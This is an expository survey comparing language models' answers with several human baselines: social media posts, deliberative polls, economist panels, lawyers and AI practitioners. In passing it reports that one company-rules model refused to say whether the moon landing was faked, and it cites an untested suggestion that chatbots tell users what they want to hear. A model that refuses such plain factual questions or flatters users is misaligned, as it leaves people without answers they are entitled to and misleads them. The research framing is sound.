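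Ranking may also change what people write. If an algorithm shows outraged posts to more people, those who write them will tend to get more likes, and Brady's earlier work suggests that they will then learn to write more such posts. Even a complete collection of posts would include these additional ones.

### Is online hostility an act?

In *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, Bor and Petersen (2022) found that people who were hostile in political discussions online were generally hostile in them offline too. Their surveys and experiments in the United States and Denmark gave little support to the popular idea that the internet turns otherwise civil people nasty. They argue that political talk seems worse online largely because hostile people are more visible there. More people can read an insult on a public page than can hear one at a dinner table.

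If Bor and Petersen are right, angry posts do come from angry people, and the main error is treating those people as typical. That fits Törnberg's finding that the people with the strongest feelings about the parties post the most. It is also consistent with Brady's results, because a writer can be hostile and still less outraged than her readers suppose. But much of Bor and Petersen's evidence is self-reported, and hostile people may misjudge how they come across.

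What people say in public also matters, whether or not it shows what they feel. If a man insults a stranger on X to amuse his followers, the stranger still has to read the insult. A study of how people talk about politics in public should count it, and a model that never wrote anything like it would differ from people in a real way. The difficulty comes when a researcher infers how people feel from how they talk.

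Surveys don't show private feeling clearly either, because respondents sometimes give the answers that sound acceptable. In Brady's study, an author who had just posted something furious may have played it down when a researcher asked about it. Some of the gap between authors' reports and readers' judgements could therefore come from authors understating their outrage, and the study can't show how much.

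### What reweighting can repair

Over-counting heavy posters is the easiest problem to fix. A researcher who knows which account wrote each post can average within accounts before averaging across them, which in the earlier example reduces the share of anger from 60% to 25%. However, an account's posts may not all come from its owner. In Pew Research Center's 2019 study, a quarter of the heaviest tweeters had used automated methods that let others post on their behalf.

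Differences between a platform's members and the population are harder to correct. Researchers who know each user's age, sex, education and politics can weight users as pollsters do, but they usually have to guess these traits from names, profiles or shared links, and drop users they can't classify. Even with perfect information, weighting has the same weakness as in surveys, because people who post may feel differently from similar people who don't.

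People who post can feel very differently from the group they belong to. Suppose a group has 1,000 conservatives, of whom 100 post about a new rule. Sixty of those who post are angry about it, and so are 90 of the 900 who stay silent. That makes 15% of the whole group angry, but 60% of those who post. If conservatives are too rare in the data, the researcher can double the weight of these 100 people. This corrects the number of conservatives, but 60% of them still appear angry.

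Pew's own method avoids part of this problem. Its researchers began with a panel of randomly chosen Americans, asked which of them used Twitter, and then asked the users for their account names. Of the 3,649 who confirmed that they used the site, 90% agreed and completed the survey. A researcher with such data has survey answers from both silent and talkative users, and can check how far the talkative ones differ. This works for positions but not for the affect in posts, because silent users haven't written any, and a post written at her request would be written for her.

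Weighting cannot correct a post that overstates what its writer feels. A researcher could ask a sample of writers what they felt, as Brady and colleagues did, and use the average gap between their reports and readers' judgements to adjust the judgements of other posts. This adjustment would be sound only if the gap were the same across the groups and topics being compared, such as liberals and conservatives or masks and abortion, and nobody has established that it is.

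Collecting all the posts on a topic, not only the prominent ones, avoids the problem of ranking, which is better than trying to correct for it afterward. A researcher who samples from people's feeds could in principle give more weight to posts that had a small chance of appearing, but usually only the platform could calculate those chances. Posts that the algorithm showed to nobody would still be missing, whatever the weights.

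## What changes if people deliberate before they are asked?

Surveys and social media posts record what people say with whatever information they have, which on many subjects is very little. In a deliberative poll, people answer twice, before and after they study and discuss the subject. A researcher who uses the second set of answers as a human baseline is comparing a model with people who have thought about the question and may have changed their minds.

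### How a deliberative poll runs

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the method in the 1980s. Organisers first survey a representative random sample on a list of proposals, such as a wealth tax. They then hand out briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts with competing views. They then answer the same survey again.

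Many of these events now take place by video. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford platform that runs rooms of 5 to 12 people without a human moderator. Speakers queue for turns of up to 45 seconds, and the group votes on when to move to the next proposal. A control group usually answers both surveys without deliberating, because people change some answers just from being asked twice.

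Fishkin's case for the method starts from how little reason people have to learn about policy. One vote almost never decides anything, so studying a tax proposal for a weekend is rarely worth a voter's time. An ordinary poll therefore measures the opinions of people who have paid little attention. But if a random sample resembles the public at the start and then deliberates under good conditions, its final opinions estimate what the whole public would think if everyone could do the same. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) quotes Fishkin's name for this, the "considered judgement of the public". For the estimate to work, the sample has to match the public in its starting attitudes as well as in demographics such as age and sex.

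Deliberation can change people's opinions substantially. In *America in One Room: Climate and Energy*, held in 2021, 962 Americans deliberated online and answered 72 questions before and after. According to *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), by Fishkin's team, their average answers changed significantly on 66 of the questions, while those of a 661-person control group hardly changed. On many issues, Republican support for climate action rose from around 35% to 55% or more, though most Republicans stayed wary of a 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and natural gas. Democrats became more supportive of building a new generation of nuclear power plants.

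Suppose a model supports one of these climate measures in 80% of its answers. The gap between its support and Republicans' support is 45 percentage points before they deliberate and 25 points afterwards, because their support rises from 35% to 55%. Both figures are correct, and the model is the same in both comparisons.

Deliberation can increase disagreement, although its advocates often stress that it can bring people together. Goyal and colleagues measured disagreement by the variance of the answers in two international forums that Stanford ran with Meta. In the 2022 forum, on the metaverse, disagreement grew on 28 of 71 questions. In the 2023 forum, on generative AI, it grew on only 4 of 44. The researchers also ranked participants on each question from least to most supportive, and found that on nearly every question the order changed more among deliberators than in the control group.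 Different people therefore held the extreme positions after deliberation, so the final distribution of opinion was not simply the first one shifted to one side.

### Do chatbots move people in the same direction?

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls to judge how chatbots influence their users. People worry that chatbots will manipulate political opinion, but not every change of mind is manipulation, and political opponents rarely agree on which changes are improvements. They might still agree that a fair discussion is a legitimate way to change someone's mind. The paper therefore compares the effect of talking to a chatbot with that of deliberating on the same proposals.

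The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls or forums held between 2019 and 2023. Some concern taxes, benefits, voting rules and energy. The others come from the American part of Meta's 2023 forum and concern chatbots, such as whether a chatbot should be as human-like as possible. They then recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific and assigned each person one of twelve topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1.

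Participants rated the proposals in their topic from 0 to 10, chatted with a model, and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters were told to discuss the topic, while the rest, the control group, talked about travel. The control group matters because half the topics are about chatbots, and using one for ten minutes might change a person's view of chatbots whatever the conversation is about. The researchers gave the models almost no instructions because they wanted to see how a model would influence an ordinary user.

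The discussions lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of participants said the model had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change for each proposal after the chats with the average change in the earlier poll. The two were positively correlated for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). There was no sign of a correlation in the travel group. The six models hardly differed in their effects, even though users rated some as much more compelling than others.

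Correlation is a fairly weak test of whether chatting has the same effects as deliberation. Suppose deliberation moves support for three proposals by +1.0, 0 and −0.5, and chatting moves it by +0.7, +0.2 and −0.05. The correlation is perfect, because each chat effect is half the deliberation effect plus 0.2. But chatting has a smaller effect overall, changes support for a proposal that deliberation leaves unchanged, and almost eliminates the one fall in support.

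The chats also did not narrow the gap between the parties. In the original polls, the distance between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points. After the chats it had grown by 0.03, which was not statistically significant. Hewitt and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but their planned analysis gave a similar result. The spread of opinion (its standard deviation) fell by about 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the chats, although the rise was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07).

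These results are compatible, because average support can change while the gap between the parties stays the same. If there are as many Democrats as Republicans and support for a proposal rises by half a point in both parties, the average rises by half a point and the gap doesn't change. If Republican support instead rises by a full point towards the Democrats' level and Democratic support stays the same, the average still rises by half a point, but the gap shrinks by a point.

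Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more than a political opponent would, but they did not test this. The results may also differ because a ten-minute chat is much shorter than a weekend of discussion with strangers, or because people who sign up to Prolific react differently from a random sample. Some of the convergence in the polls may also come from asking people twice. In Meta's 2023 forum, Goyal and colleagues found that the variance in answers to a typical question fell by 9.3% among deliberators but also by 5.8% in the control group.

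*DeliberationBench* measures a model's influence on people, not its resemblance to them. A chatbot that declines to say whether it supports a wealth tax gives no opinion to compare with anyone's, but it can still change a user's mind by explaining how the tax would work. A model whose answers matched the panel's final opinions perfectly might argue for them so badly that it moved users away from them. The positive correlation is therefore not evidence that these six models share the views of an informed public. Hewitt and colleagues also don't want developers to train models to maximise the score, since a model might sometimes inform people better than a deliberative poll does.

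### A public that wrote the rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation, asked the public how an AI chatbot should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports what 1,002 Americans answered and what happened when the researchers trained a model on the result. The sample matched American adults on age, gender, income and region, but it excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had given poor data in a pilot.

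The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Each participant had to cast at least 30 votes (agree, disagree or pass) before adding a statement. Participants wrote 1,127 statements, and moderators kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive material and requests that training could not meet.

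A simple majority was not enough for a statement to become a rule. Polis sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike, and here it found two. The researchers gave each statement a consensus score by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement:

consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it scores 0.475, although most participants support it. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own rules. The resulting cut-off of 0.723 is strict. A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72 and just misses it.

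About half of the ideas in the public's rules also appear in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. The public's rules mostly describe what a chatbot should do, while Anthropic's more often describe what it should avoid. Anthropic drew on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The public seems to have written nearly all of its rules itself, though one echoes Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

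The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their rules. They used Constitutional AI, which trains a model to prefer answers that fit a list of written rules. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters saw little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It was also more likely to answer factual questions that some people dispute. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the model trained on the company's rules refused to answer.

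On OpinionQA, the survey-based test from Santurkar and colleagues, the public's rules made the model less like the public. It scored two to three percentage points lower than the other model with every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The order of the groups did not measurably change. Huang and colleagues think the public's model scored lower because it more often declined to give a political opinion, in line with the rules about being unbiased.

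This is awkward for anyone who uses a closeness score to measure how well a model serves the public. Americans have opinions about guns and about how a chatbot should talk about guns, and a model can follow the second set of opinions only by not expressing the first. Researchers who used only the survey would conclude that public input had made the model slightly less representative.

Participants in Huang and colleagues' study deliberated much less than people in a deliberative poll do, although the paper describes Polis as a platform for online deliberation. Nobody briefed them or introduced them to an expert. They could read other people's statements but could not ask the writers for their reasons or answer an objection. They cast 34 votes each on average, so most of them judged only a small part of the list. Nobody voted on the same statements before and after, so the data can't show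 whether taking part changed anyone's mind. Revel and Pénigaud argue that tools of this kind require little or no reflection, and Huang and colleagues expect that real discussion would give "a more reflective public voice".

Voting also gives people who are outvoted no way to persuade the rest. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. The consensus score softens this by giving each of the two groups something close to a veto, but a minority too small or too scattered to form its own group lacks that protection.

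### Can models play the deliberators?

If models could replace the participants, researchers could have a deliberative baseline for any question at almost no cost. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this against a real 2017 South Korean panel on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed participants before they received information, again after presentations and study materials, and finally after a three-day session.

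For each of six models, the researchers created 498 simulated citizens from real respondents' records, each with an age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated citizens chose a side, read short summaries of both cases, chose again, and then debated in groups of six for three rounds. In a second version of the debate, which the researchers call a sealed monologue, each citizen saw only its own earlier contributions. The table shows the percentage of those who chose a side who favoured resuming construction.

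| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

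The real panel backed the reactors, but all six simulated panels ended up against them. Only the Claude-Haiku-5.5 panel started close to where the real panel did, and it moved away as soon as it read the summaries. Most of the simulated panels ended up in nearly the same place whether or not their members could see what the others had written, so other members' arguments were not necessary for much of the apparent persuasion.

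Another test showed that the simulated citizens responded oddly to each other's arguments. The researchers gave them an argument against their current position and varied only its label. With GPT-6-sol, 74.5% switched sides when the argument had no source, 18.1% when it was attributed to "another participant", and 92.6% when it was labeled as their own previous contribution. Telling the models each respondent's real first answer brought the final shares closer to the panel's, but mostly because the simulated citizens then took the side they were told was theirs.

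When asked directly, all six models answered correctly that the real panel had recommended resuming construction. The match was still poor, and giving the reactors fictional names did not improve it. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning throughout, and because the real participants had three days, moderators and experts, while the simulated ones had two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each. But the more limited briefing and discussion cannot explain the poor match at the start, before either had begun.

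Models made different errors in an American test. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) had five models play participants in the first *America in One Room*, a 2019 deliberative poll with 526 registered voters. On five questions about political opponents, such as whether "those people" think clearly, the real participants became 0.21 points less hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-5.1 became 0.50 points more hostile after reading the briefing. Hostility fell five to seven times as much in Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B as it did in people, and DeepSeek V3 barely changed.

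Wali and Tayyab attribute this to the models relying on stereotypes of how partisans answer instead of working through the briefing. One of their checks suggests that adding any long text to the prompt also shifts the models' answers. When they replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, GPT-5.1's and Gemini's answers both became 0.75 points less hostile, more than three times the human change, even though the articles gave no reason to think better of Republicans. A study without such a check could mistake this shift for persuasion.

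### Objections to the deliberative baseline

Organisers invite people at random, but those invited decide whether to spend a weekend, or several evenings, discussing policy with strangers. Those who accept may be more curious or more open to persuasion than those who refuse. Organisers pay participants and weight the sample, but, as in a survey, they can't weight for openness because nobody knows how open the people who stayed at home are. Fishkin's team replies that a good random sample is still likely to be more representative than the voters in a low-turnout election. This is a fair defence of the method as a form of democracy, but the better comparison for a human baseline is an ordinary survey, which takes twenty minutes instead of a weekend.

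The control group addresses only part of this objection. It can show that the event changed the participants' minds, but not that the people who declined would have changed theirs in the same way.

Critics also object that someone has to choose which facts and arguments go into the briefing, and a different choice might have led the same people to different opinions. Hewitt and colleagues concede that no such choice comes from a "view from nowhere". Organisers try to limit the problem by using materials that cover both sides and experts who disagree, and participants can raise points that the briefing missed. People who answer an ordinary survey have also been exposed to facts and arguments, through advertisements, friends and news feeds, and nobody tried to balance those. Researchers could test how much the choice of briefing matters by giving two random halves of a sample briefings written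 by different teams and checking whether they reach the same opinions.

Revel and Pénigaud object that participants still have to choose among options that the organisers wrote. Most policy problems are open-ended, and a panel that would have preferred another option cannot choose it. Polis avoids this by having participants write the statements, but it gives up nearly all the discussion. Fixed options are useful for comparing people with a model because both can answer exactly the same question, though the comparison then covers only what the organisers thought to ask.

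The most serious difficulty is that the informed public does not exist. After the 2021 event, only a few hundred of tens of millions of Republicans had new opinions about climate policy. The philosopher Cristina Lafont asks why people who took no part, and may disagree with the outcome, should feel it represents them. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* gives Fishkin's answer, that the sample stands for the whole public as it would be under good conditions, and adds that organisers can publicise the panel's reasons or let many more people deliberate. It also reports that a year later, taking part still affected how people linked climate policy to their vote, so participants had not changed their answers just to be polite in front of a moderator.

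Opinions formed in a deliberation are not the opinions of people who did not take part. If a model's answers are close to those of Republicans who deliberated, a researcher can say that it resembles what Republicans might think if they studied the matter, provided that the sample and the briefing were sound, but not that it resembles Republicans in general. The estimate also goes out of date, perhaps faster than a survey does, because it depends on what was in the briefing. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because they judged that the relevant facts had changed too much within a few years.

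### One model, before and after

The obvious experiment would be to score one model's default answers against a panel's opinions before and after deliberation. No published study appears to do this. *DeliberationBench* compares changes in users with changes in participants, and Wali and Tayyab compare the size of the shifts. Jang and colleagues come closest, but they compare simulated citizens at each stage with the real panel at the same stage.

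Their figures do allow a rough comparison, but the result would depend heavily on how undecided people are treated. Among panellists who chose a side, support for resuming construction of the reactors rose from 57.0% to 59.2%, so switching from the initial baseline to the final one could change a model's distance from the panel by at most 2.2 points. But 35.8% of the panel was undecided at the start and only 3.3% at the end. Among all panellists, support for resuming construction rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting it rose from about 28% to 39%.

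When the researchers let the simulated citizens reserve judgement before reading anything, 11% of those simulated by GPT-6-sol did so, which is closer to the real panel's share after deliberation than before it. With Claude-Haiku-5.5, 46% did, which is closer to the panel's share before deliberation. These are steered answers to one question in one country, so they are weak evidence about default answers in general.

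A proper study would not be expensive, because the responses from the first *America in One Room* are public. A researcher could put the same questions to current models with no persona and no briefing, then score the answers against participants' responses from before and after deliberation. Where a poll has a control group, the control group's second survey should serve as a third baseline. Otherwise the researcher could credit deliberation with a change that came from asking people the same question twice.

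## What changes if experts are the baseline?

In a deliberative poll, experts brief the participants but don't vote. With an expert baseline, researchers compare the model's answers with the experts' own. This makes sense for a model that answers questions about medicine or tax, where most people would rather have a specialist's view than the average voter's. The choice of baseline matters more the further experts and the public differ, and in economics they differ a great deal.

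### Economists and average Americans

Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, compared two groups' answers to 19 policy questions. One was the Economic Experts Panel, 41 senior economists at leading American universities whom the University of Chicago polls regularly. The other was a representative sample of about 1,000 American households. On average, the share who agreed with a statement differed by 35 percentage points between the two groups.

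| Statement, in short | Public agrees | Economists agree | Economists unsure or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax costs less than fuel standards for cars | 23% | 93% | 5% |
| "Buy American" rules help factory employment | 76% | 11% | 31% |
| The NAFTA trade agreement left Americans better off | 46% | 95% | 5% |
| The 2009 stimulus will be worth its cost | 43% | 53% | 33% |
| School vouchers would help most students | 56% | 51% | 43% |

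The gap between economists and the public tended to be widest where economists agreed most with one another. Even the close match on vouchers is partly misleading, because 43% of economists had no firm view, compared with 9% of the public.

Politics explains little of the gap. When Sapienza and Zingales kept only Democrats who trusted markets, whose general attitudes resembled the economists', the gap shrank from 35 points to 30. Telling people what economists think also did little to close it. Support for the carbon tax rose from 23% to 26% among people who first heard that nearly all economic experts preferred it, but agreement that stock prices are hard to predict fell from 55% to 42%.

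The two groups may instead have been answering different questions. Among economists, 92% agreed that the stimulus had lowered unemployment, but only 53% agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. Among the public, 46% agreed with the first statement and 43% with the second, perhaps because people read both as questions about whether the stimulus was a good idea. On the carbon tax, economists probably assumed that the government would return the revenue to taxpayers. When the researchers presented this as a promise to people who supported fuel standards, only 17% changed their minds, and about half of the rest said they didn't trust the government to keep it. The researchers had also simplified the wording for the public, which could explain some of the difference.

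A decade later, the Economics Observatory, a website about economic research, reported a similar comparison on ten newer statements. Among those with an opinion, 7% of economists and 80% of the public thought a law against excessive prices during market shocks would benefit the economy. But all of the economists and 95% of the public agreed that securing supplies of computer chips should be a national priority, so the public sometimes shares the experts' consensus. The average gap was 25 percentage points. This is weak evidence that economists and the public have moved closer, because the public sample was only 100 online participants and the calculation left out people without an opinion.

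### Fifteen models and the economists' most common answer

In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) used the same panel and its European and finance counterparts as a human baseline for fifteen models from five companies. Their data contain 45,983 answers by 179 economists to 885 propositions, published between 2011 and January 2026. They asked each model to choose one of five options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and told it that it was an expert academic economist, so the results describe steered answers.

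For each proposition, the target was the option chosen most often by the economists who gave an answer. An exact match means the model chose the same option, and a near match means its choice was at most one step away.

| Model | Exact match | Near match |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 64.6% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.6% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 96.6% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 51.6% | 85.1% |
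| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 78.0% |

The near-match rates are less impressive than they look because about 82% of the economists' votes, excluding abstentions, were "agree" or an adjacent option. A program that always answered "agree" would therefore rarely be far from a typical economist's answer.

A better baseline for the models' exact-match rates is how often individual economists chose their panel's most common answer, which was 52.4% of the time. Thirteen of the fifteen models chose it more often.

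A model that always gave the consensus answer would represent economists poorly, because economists disagree with each other. On average, two economists who answered the same questions gave the same answer 39% of the time, while two models did so 69% of the time. Economists chose "strongly agree" in 13% of cases and the models in 0.1%. Scoring models by how often they match the most common answer doesn't penalise this uniformity.

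The problem also appears outside economics. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports that models playing different computer security experts tended to give moderate, generic answers, while real experts often contradicted one another. The experts' answers also changed from one survey year to the next, but the models' largely stayed the same.

Gürdal and Torul found that the models made larger errors when economists disagreed more. Each additional point in the standard deviation of the economists' votes was associated with the models' answers being 0.43 of a step further from the economists' most common answer. Adjusting for disagreement and uncertainty among economists also removed most of the models' apparent decline on recent questions. They conclude that models rely on a clear consensus in their training text.

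They may be right, but the score would be lower on divided questions anyway. If 80% of economists agree with a proposition, an economist picked at random matches the most common answer 80% of the time. If 35% agree, 33% are uncertain and 32% disagree, the figure is 35%, even if the economists are just as skilled. The most common answer to such a question is also weak evidence of the right one, a limitation that Gürdal and Torul acknowledge.

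The choice of economists for the baseline also matters. All fifteen models matched American panellists more often than European ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 3.2 percentage points. That model also agreed about two points more often with economists from Chicago and the Hoover Institution, who tend to favour markets, than with those from Harvard, MIT and Berkeley. But on propositions that divide the two groups, the written reasons of fourteen of the fifteen models were closer to an imitation of MIT's Daron Acemoglu than to one of Hoover's John Cochrane. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both imitations, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison with real votes.

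The study includes no answers from the public, so these figures can't show that the models are closer to economists than to the public. That comparison requires both groups to have answered the same questions.

### A hidden fee, judged by lay people and lawyers

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) had such data for a question about contracts. Courts often have to decide what a reasonable person would think, and Arbel, a law professor, wanted to know whether models could help them estimate this. In an earlier study, Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Roseanna Sommers told respondents about a customer who was promised no fees but whose contract, in the small print, allowed a $2.99 charge on every payment. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far the customer had consented to the charge, how fair it was, and how likely a court was to enforce it.

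Lay people saw more consent than legally trained respondents did and thought enforcement was more likely. Arbel says the trained group came from the Harvard and Yale law schools, but in a footnote he mentions 92 clerks in California courts instead, so it isn't entirely clear who the experts were.

Arbel put the questions to eight models many times and averaged each model's ratings for consent (c), fairness (f) and enforcement (e). He then measured how far these averages were from those of each human group:

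distance = √[(c − c′)² + (f − f′)² + (e − e′)²]

Here c′, f′ and e′ are the group's averages. Suppose lay people average 4, 3 and 5, lawyers average 3, 2 and 3.5, and a model averages 3, 2 and 5. The model's distance from lay people is √(1 + 1 + 0), or 1.41, and its distance from lawyers is √(0 + 0 + 2.25), or 1.5. The model counts as closer to lay people even though its averages match the lawyers' exactly on two of the three questions.

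Five of the eight models were closer to lay people, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium were closer to the lawyers. This is a thin majority, since eight coin tosses produce at least five heads 36% of the time.

The results also differed across the three questions. On average, the models were close to lay people on enforcement and about midway between lay people and lawyers on consent. They rated the fee as less fair than lay people did, which was closer to the lawyers' rating. However, lay people and lawyers had not differed significantly on fairness in the original study, so this is weak evidence of whose view the models share. All eight models rated enforcement highest and fairness lowest, but so did both lay people and lawyers.

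Arbel had also told the models to play ordinary people. Each simulated respondent had a persona with details such as age, income, religion and party, drawn from a pool designed to resemble the American population. In a separate run without personas, six of the eight models were further from lay people. On average, personas brought the models about 0.3 points closer to lay people on each question, but did not significantly change their distance from the lawyers. Arbel concludes that the models do not "by default" talk like law school graduates, but he based that claim on a comparison that used personas. The models' default answers may be closer to the lawyers' answers than the headline result suggests.

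Arbel's explanation is that models learn from how people talk about everyday disputes as well as from legal texts. He supports it with an experiment on negligence. Legal textbooks stress the cost of a precaution, but lay people in an earlier study cared more about whether other people usually took it. Their ratings on a 21-point scale changed by 5.0 points when the precaution became common and by 1.1 when it became cheap. The models' ratings changed by 9.7 and 4.4 points. Like lay people, the models gave more weight to custom than to cost, but they responded to cost about four times as strongly as lay people did, possibly because of the textbooks.

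### Default answers about science

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested chatbots without personas. They showed 192 lay people, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, conclusions from psychology and medical journals. Some were broad statements such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Respondents rated on five-point scales how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was. These are the differences from lay people's ratings of the broad statements:

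| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Both chatbots' ratings were closer to lay people's than to those of the psychologists or biomedical researchers. But the chatbots didn't share lay people's views, since they gave higher ratings than both lay people and scientists.

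The result also depends on who counts as an expert. The study's "other experts", who included humanities scholars and people who did not state their field, gave ratings that did not differ significantly from lay people's. A baseline of everyone with a graduate degree would therefore have hidden some of the caution of researchers in the relevant fields.

### People who build AI

The people who build AI systems are the obvious experts on the values that should guide those systems. In *Are We Aligned?*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) compared models with 140 AI practitioners and a sample of 607 people matched to the American population. The human answers came from a 2022 study. Respondents chose the five most important of twelve values, rated the importance of values in medicine, banking, marketing and streaming, and said which of two conflicting values should come first.

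The researchers measured closeness with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. These are the averages for the eight models that gave the most consistent answers, calculated from the published scores:

| Task | American sample | AI practitioners | Models closer to practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose five values | 0.47 | 0.79 | 8 of 8 |
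| Rate values in context | 0.70 | 0.68 | 5 of 8 |
| Resolve conflicts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 7 of 8 |

Only the first task clearly supports Yamani and colleagues' conclusion that the models are generally closer to practitioners. On that task, the models and the practitioners had the same top five: fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability. The American public sample's top five differed only in including performance, meaning how well a system works, instead of fairness. On the second task, the models were slightly closer to the public on average. On the third, the two human groups agreed so much that the choice of baseline hardly mattered.

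The models' priorities changed when the task became practical. When asked to rank the features of an imaginary product, such as a blood sugar monitoring system, the models put performance first or second in three of the four settings. This looks more like the public's list than the practitioners', but neither group ranked those features, so a direct comparison isn't possible.

The researchers suggest that models absorb the values of the people who design them and of the skilled workers who rate their answers. If so, a model's closeness to practitioners may reflect who influenced it rather than expertise. Someone who builds a credit-scoring system knows more than its users about how it can fail, but not necessarily about how much privacy users should give up for accuracy.

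### Who gets onto a panel

Most expert baselines are small. If 35 members of the Chicago panel answer a question and two change their minds, the result moves by almost six percentage points. The organisers choose members from different regions, generations and parties, but every member holds a senior post at an elite university. The panel had 35 men and 6 women, with an average age of 61, when the Economics Observatory described it.

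The panellists also answer under their own names. Sapienza and Zingales suspect that some treat the questions like an exam and give the answer that fits the published research, even if they would recommend a different policy. The panellists face the same pressure from an audience as people who post on social media, though their audience is other economists.

Recruiting more widely can still produce a small, unrepresentative sample. The survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) took about eight hours, and 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted (3%) completed it. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less cited than those invited. Only two came from the researchers' list of well-known economists, which included the Chicago panel. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference to the results.

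Karger and colleagues compared economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and the general public. All five groups expected annual economic growth of about 2.5% around 2030. They disagreed more about growth if AI overtook people at most tasks by then. In that scenario, the median forecast for the late 2040s was 3.5% among economists, 5.3% among AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, and 4.5% among the public. A model that predicted 5% would be close to the AI specialists but further from the economists than from the public. Forecasts varied even more within the groups than between them.

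### Facts and values

The same study shows why an expert baseline suits some questions better than others. Economists and the public made similar forecasts for 2030 but wanted different policies. Among economists, 72% supported retraining workers, 37% a universal basic income, and 14% a government job guarantee. The public supported all three. Part of this disagreement may be factual, since the groups could expect a job guarantee to have different effects. The rest is about what a society owes people who lose their work, and expertise in economics doesn't entitle anyone to a larger say on that question.

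Many questions mix facts and values. Economists are well placed to judge whether a carbon tax reduces emissions more cheaply than fuel standards, but whether the cheapest policy is the best one also depends on who pays and whether the government will keep its promises. If a model's answer matches economists' view that the tax is cheaper, that is some evidence that the answer is right. An answer that the country should adopt the tax is a position in a political argument, even if economists share it.

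Some philosophers think there can also be experts on moral questions. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that proposals for "artificial moral experts" rest on this assumption, which is still debated. A professional ethicist knows the arguments and can spot an inconsistent position. But we can't check an ethicist's judgments against what happened, as we can with a forecaster's predictions.

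### Advice that people rate as highly as an expert's

Several studies have tested whether AI can give moral advice as well as an expert. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, had GPT-4 answer twenty dilemmas that the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah had answered in The Ethicist, his *New York Times* column. They gave it one of Appiah's replies so that it could copy his style. Their 187 participants were online workers, business students and a panel of 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi.

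Participants who did not know the source rated the two sets of advice about equally useful. When forced to choose between two replies, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The expert panel chose GPT-4's reply 55.5% of the time, but with so few experts this could easily be chance.

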